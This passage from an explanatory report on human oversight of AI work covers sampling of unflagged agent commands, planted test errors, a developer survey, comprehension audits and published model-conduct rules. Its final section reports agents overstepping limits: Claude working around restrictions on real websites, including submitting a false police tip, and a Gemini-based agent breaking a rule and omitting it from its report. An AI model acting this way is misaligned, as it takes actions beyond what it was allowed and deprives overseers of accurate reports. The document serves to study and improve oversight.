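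The drawback is that the other 986 commands run without review, and one of them is dangerous. Even a perfect reviewer therefore can't raise the overall catch rate above 90%. The reviewer also gets a distorted picture of the agent, because types of error that the screen can't recognise never appear in the queue. If the number of alerts falls from 14 to seven, the reviewer can't tell from the queue whether the agent has become safer or the screen has become worse at spotting its errors.

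Checking a random sample of unflagged items can reveal the difference. A reviewer who checks 50 of the 986 each day will come across the dangerous type about once every 20 days. The reviewer also has to recognise it, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had let through. The sample should therefore go to people with time to investigate, not to someone clicking through prompts.

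Screening can also attract more work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied how projects changed when they adopted Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025. At first, pull requests rose sharply and maintainers did more reviewing. Later, people submitted fewer pull requests, but the increase in those from bots persisted. Projects merged people's pull requests faster than before and took longer over those from bots.

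Most of these bots were older, rule-based programs, so the result may not apply to today's coding agents. Faster merging also does not necessarily mean better review. Still, the study gives a reason to combine automated review with limits on what can be submitted, like those at DataFusion, because authors who expect quick feedback with no effort may send in work they would otherwise have checked or dropped.

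### Planting known errors

Airport security can measure how often screeners catch threats during normal work. X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the machine then displays a message saying that the item was fictional. It also displays a message when they miss one. Managers learn how many of these threats each screener finds, and screeners see threats more often than they would in real passengers' bags alone.

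An organisation could do the same with AI work, for example by slipping an altered dose into a drafted message. The precision of the result depends on how many errors it plants. If reviewers catch a share *C* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*C*(1 − *C*) / *n*).

A team that catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way takes about 370 planted errors. A hospital could collect that many across a department in a few months, but ranking individual doctors on a handful each would be unfair.

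Planted errors may also keep reviewers looking for flaws. The hypothetical reviewer from the discussion of rare errors, with a *d′* of 2, catches 10% of flaws when they make up 1% of items. If planted errors raise that share to 5%, a reviewer using the threshold that minimises mistakes catches 32% of flaws and wrongly flags 0.7% of sound items. This works only if the reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones.

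Experiments on visual search support the idea. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of frequent targets with full feedback worked, and people then kept a better threshold for reporting targets while they were rare. People became more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one, so an organisation should expect more false alarms too. For AI work, the nearest evidence comes from the programmers who caught more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice may also have helped them.

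Planting errors carries risks. A planted overdose must never reach a patient, so the software has to withdraw it whatever the reviewer decides. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, but organisations can copy only the failures they already know about, so reviewers might become very good at finding familiar errors without getting better at finding new ones. Reviewers deserve to know that planted errors exist, even if they don't know when to expect one, because otherwise the exercise may seem like a trap.

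### What helped developers keep up

Most of these measures need an organisation to pay for them and protect the time they take. Newman and colleagues studied this kind of support at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented in the company's repositories, receiving 2,590 usable responses between July and August 2026.

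Of the developers who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted programming arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI to review code or saw AI-written comments did not report less trouble keeping up, and neither did those who did so more often. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble than those who didn't, probably because people turn to it when they are overwhelmed. The survey can't establish cause, and 82% of respondents used AI for review, which left few non-users for comparison.

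Among the same developers, 78% of those asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. These answers are compatible with difficulty keeping up if the volume of code grew faster than the speed of review. But they are self-reports, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers suggested helpful ways to deal with the other main problems of AI review, such as long-winded or inaccurate comments, but not with overreliance.

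Survey respondents also marked which other practices they had used or seen, then picked up to two as the most helpful. The last column is the number who picked a practice divided by the number who had used or seen it.

| Practice | Used or seen it | Picked it as most helpful | Picks among those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% | about 66% |
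| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made their choices | 36% | 26% | about 72% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | about 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | about 59% |
| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% | about 37% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | about 83% |
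| Meetings or messages about good review culture | 22% | 3% | about 14% |

The practices with the most votes give work back to the author, who can do it with the least effort. An author who runs an AI review and fixes what it finds saves a colleague from reading the flawed version. Training sessions do much better in the last column than in the overall ranking because few people had tried them. That column is also biased, since someone who knew only two practices would almost have to pick both. Messages about culture do badly on both measures.

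An explanation from the author is useful only if the author understands the change. Developers said that descriptions with missing context had become less common with AI-assisted programming, presumably because AI readily writes descriptions. But 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said they met them less often. A well-written description may therefore hide that nobody on the team knows why the code works.

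The study did not measure whether any of the practices caught more errors, and only 9% of the invited developers responded. The results are still a good guide to what reviewers would welcome and a reasonable place to start testing.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose directly checking whether people in AI research understand the work they approve. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. On Anthropic's scale, a person still supervises and approves work that Claude leads, but the definition does not require that person to understand it.

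In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, which might be one experiment or the result of hundreds of agent runs. They then question the people responsible, much as in the oral defence of a thesis, and those people must answer without help from AI. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it. Good familiarity with the findings and analysis is enough. The team doesn't have to explain a neural network's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

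Somebody on the team must understand each important part, but no one person has to know everything. If the team fails, it stops developing that piece of work and any release that depends on it until it fixes the problem. The team can appeal. Repeated failures would suspend its permission to release anything and could force it to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditing a random sample takes less work than auditing everything. If one in five pieces of work has nobody who properly understands it, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one such piece. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to study their work more carefully when they know an auditor might ask about it. This fits the experiments in which accountability for accuracy reduced automation bias, though accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots.

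The audits are still a proposal, and they test understanding rather than error detection. The programmers who produced evidence of a defect without recognising it might have explained the code quite well. People could also have an AI teach them the answers the night before, which would be harmless if they learned how the work functions, but less so if they only learned to sound as if they did. A trial could compare how many planted errors audited and unaudited teams catch.

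The audits also depend on clear authority to stop the work. That authority has to be in place before anyone fails an audit, because a laboratory under pressure to release a model would have a strong reason to overrule the auditor.

### Rules for the AI system's own conduct

A reviewer's job is easier if the AI system works in a way that people can follow, reports its failures and stops before doing something irreversible. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how their models should behave cover these points.

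Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that a model working at great speed may have to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is usually worth the delay just before one. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting, such as making its choices clear and reversible. If it can't do a task as specified, it should report this instead of bypassing a safeguard. It also should not hand over weaker work while pretending to have done its best.

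The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has agents work within an agreed scope, which covers the smaller goals an agent may pursue, the side effects and costs that are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for approval. The scope also has an end point, after which the agent stops unless somebody renews the agreement. The model should tell users about significant things it did or failed to do that they may not know about.

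Models do not always comply with restrictions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, the opposite of what its constitution asks for. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting this took two months, which the police called "unacceptable".

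Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restriction works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The incidents alone aren't enough to calculate how often Claude complies, because that would also require counting the times it met a restriction and stopped.

The currency-conversion agent built on Google's Gemini 3 similarly broke a rule and left this out of its report. Reviewers have a chance to repair the damage if an agent reports breaking a rule, so a useful test would measure rule-breaking and reporting separately. Researchers could give agents tasks with a blocked step, then count how often they stop and how often they report using a workaround.

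Agents also need to limit how often they pause, because people stop reading the prompts if one appears at every doubtful step. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. An agent that paused only for those actions would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions, leaving time to read each request, but it would still have to recognise which actions were irreversible.
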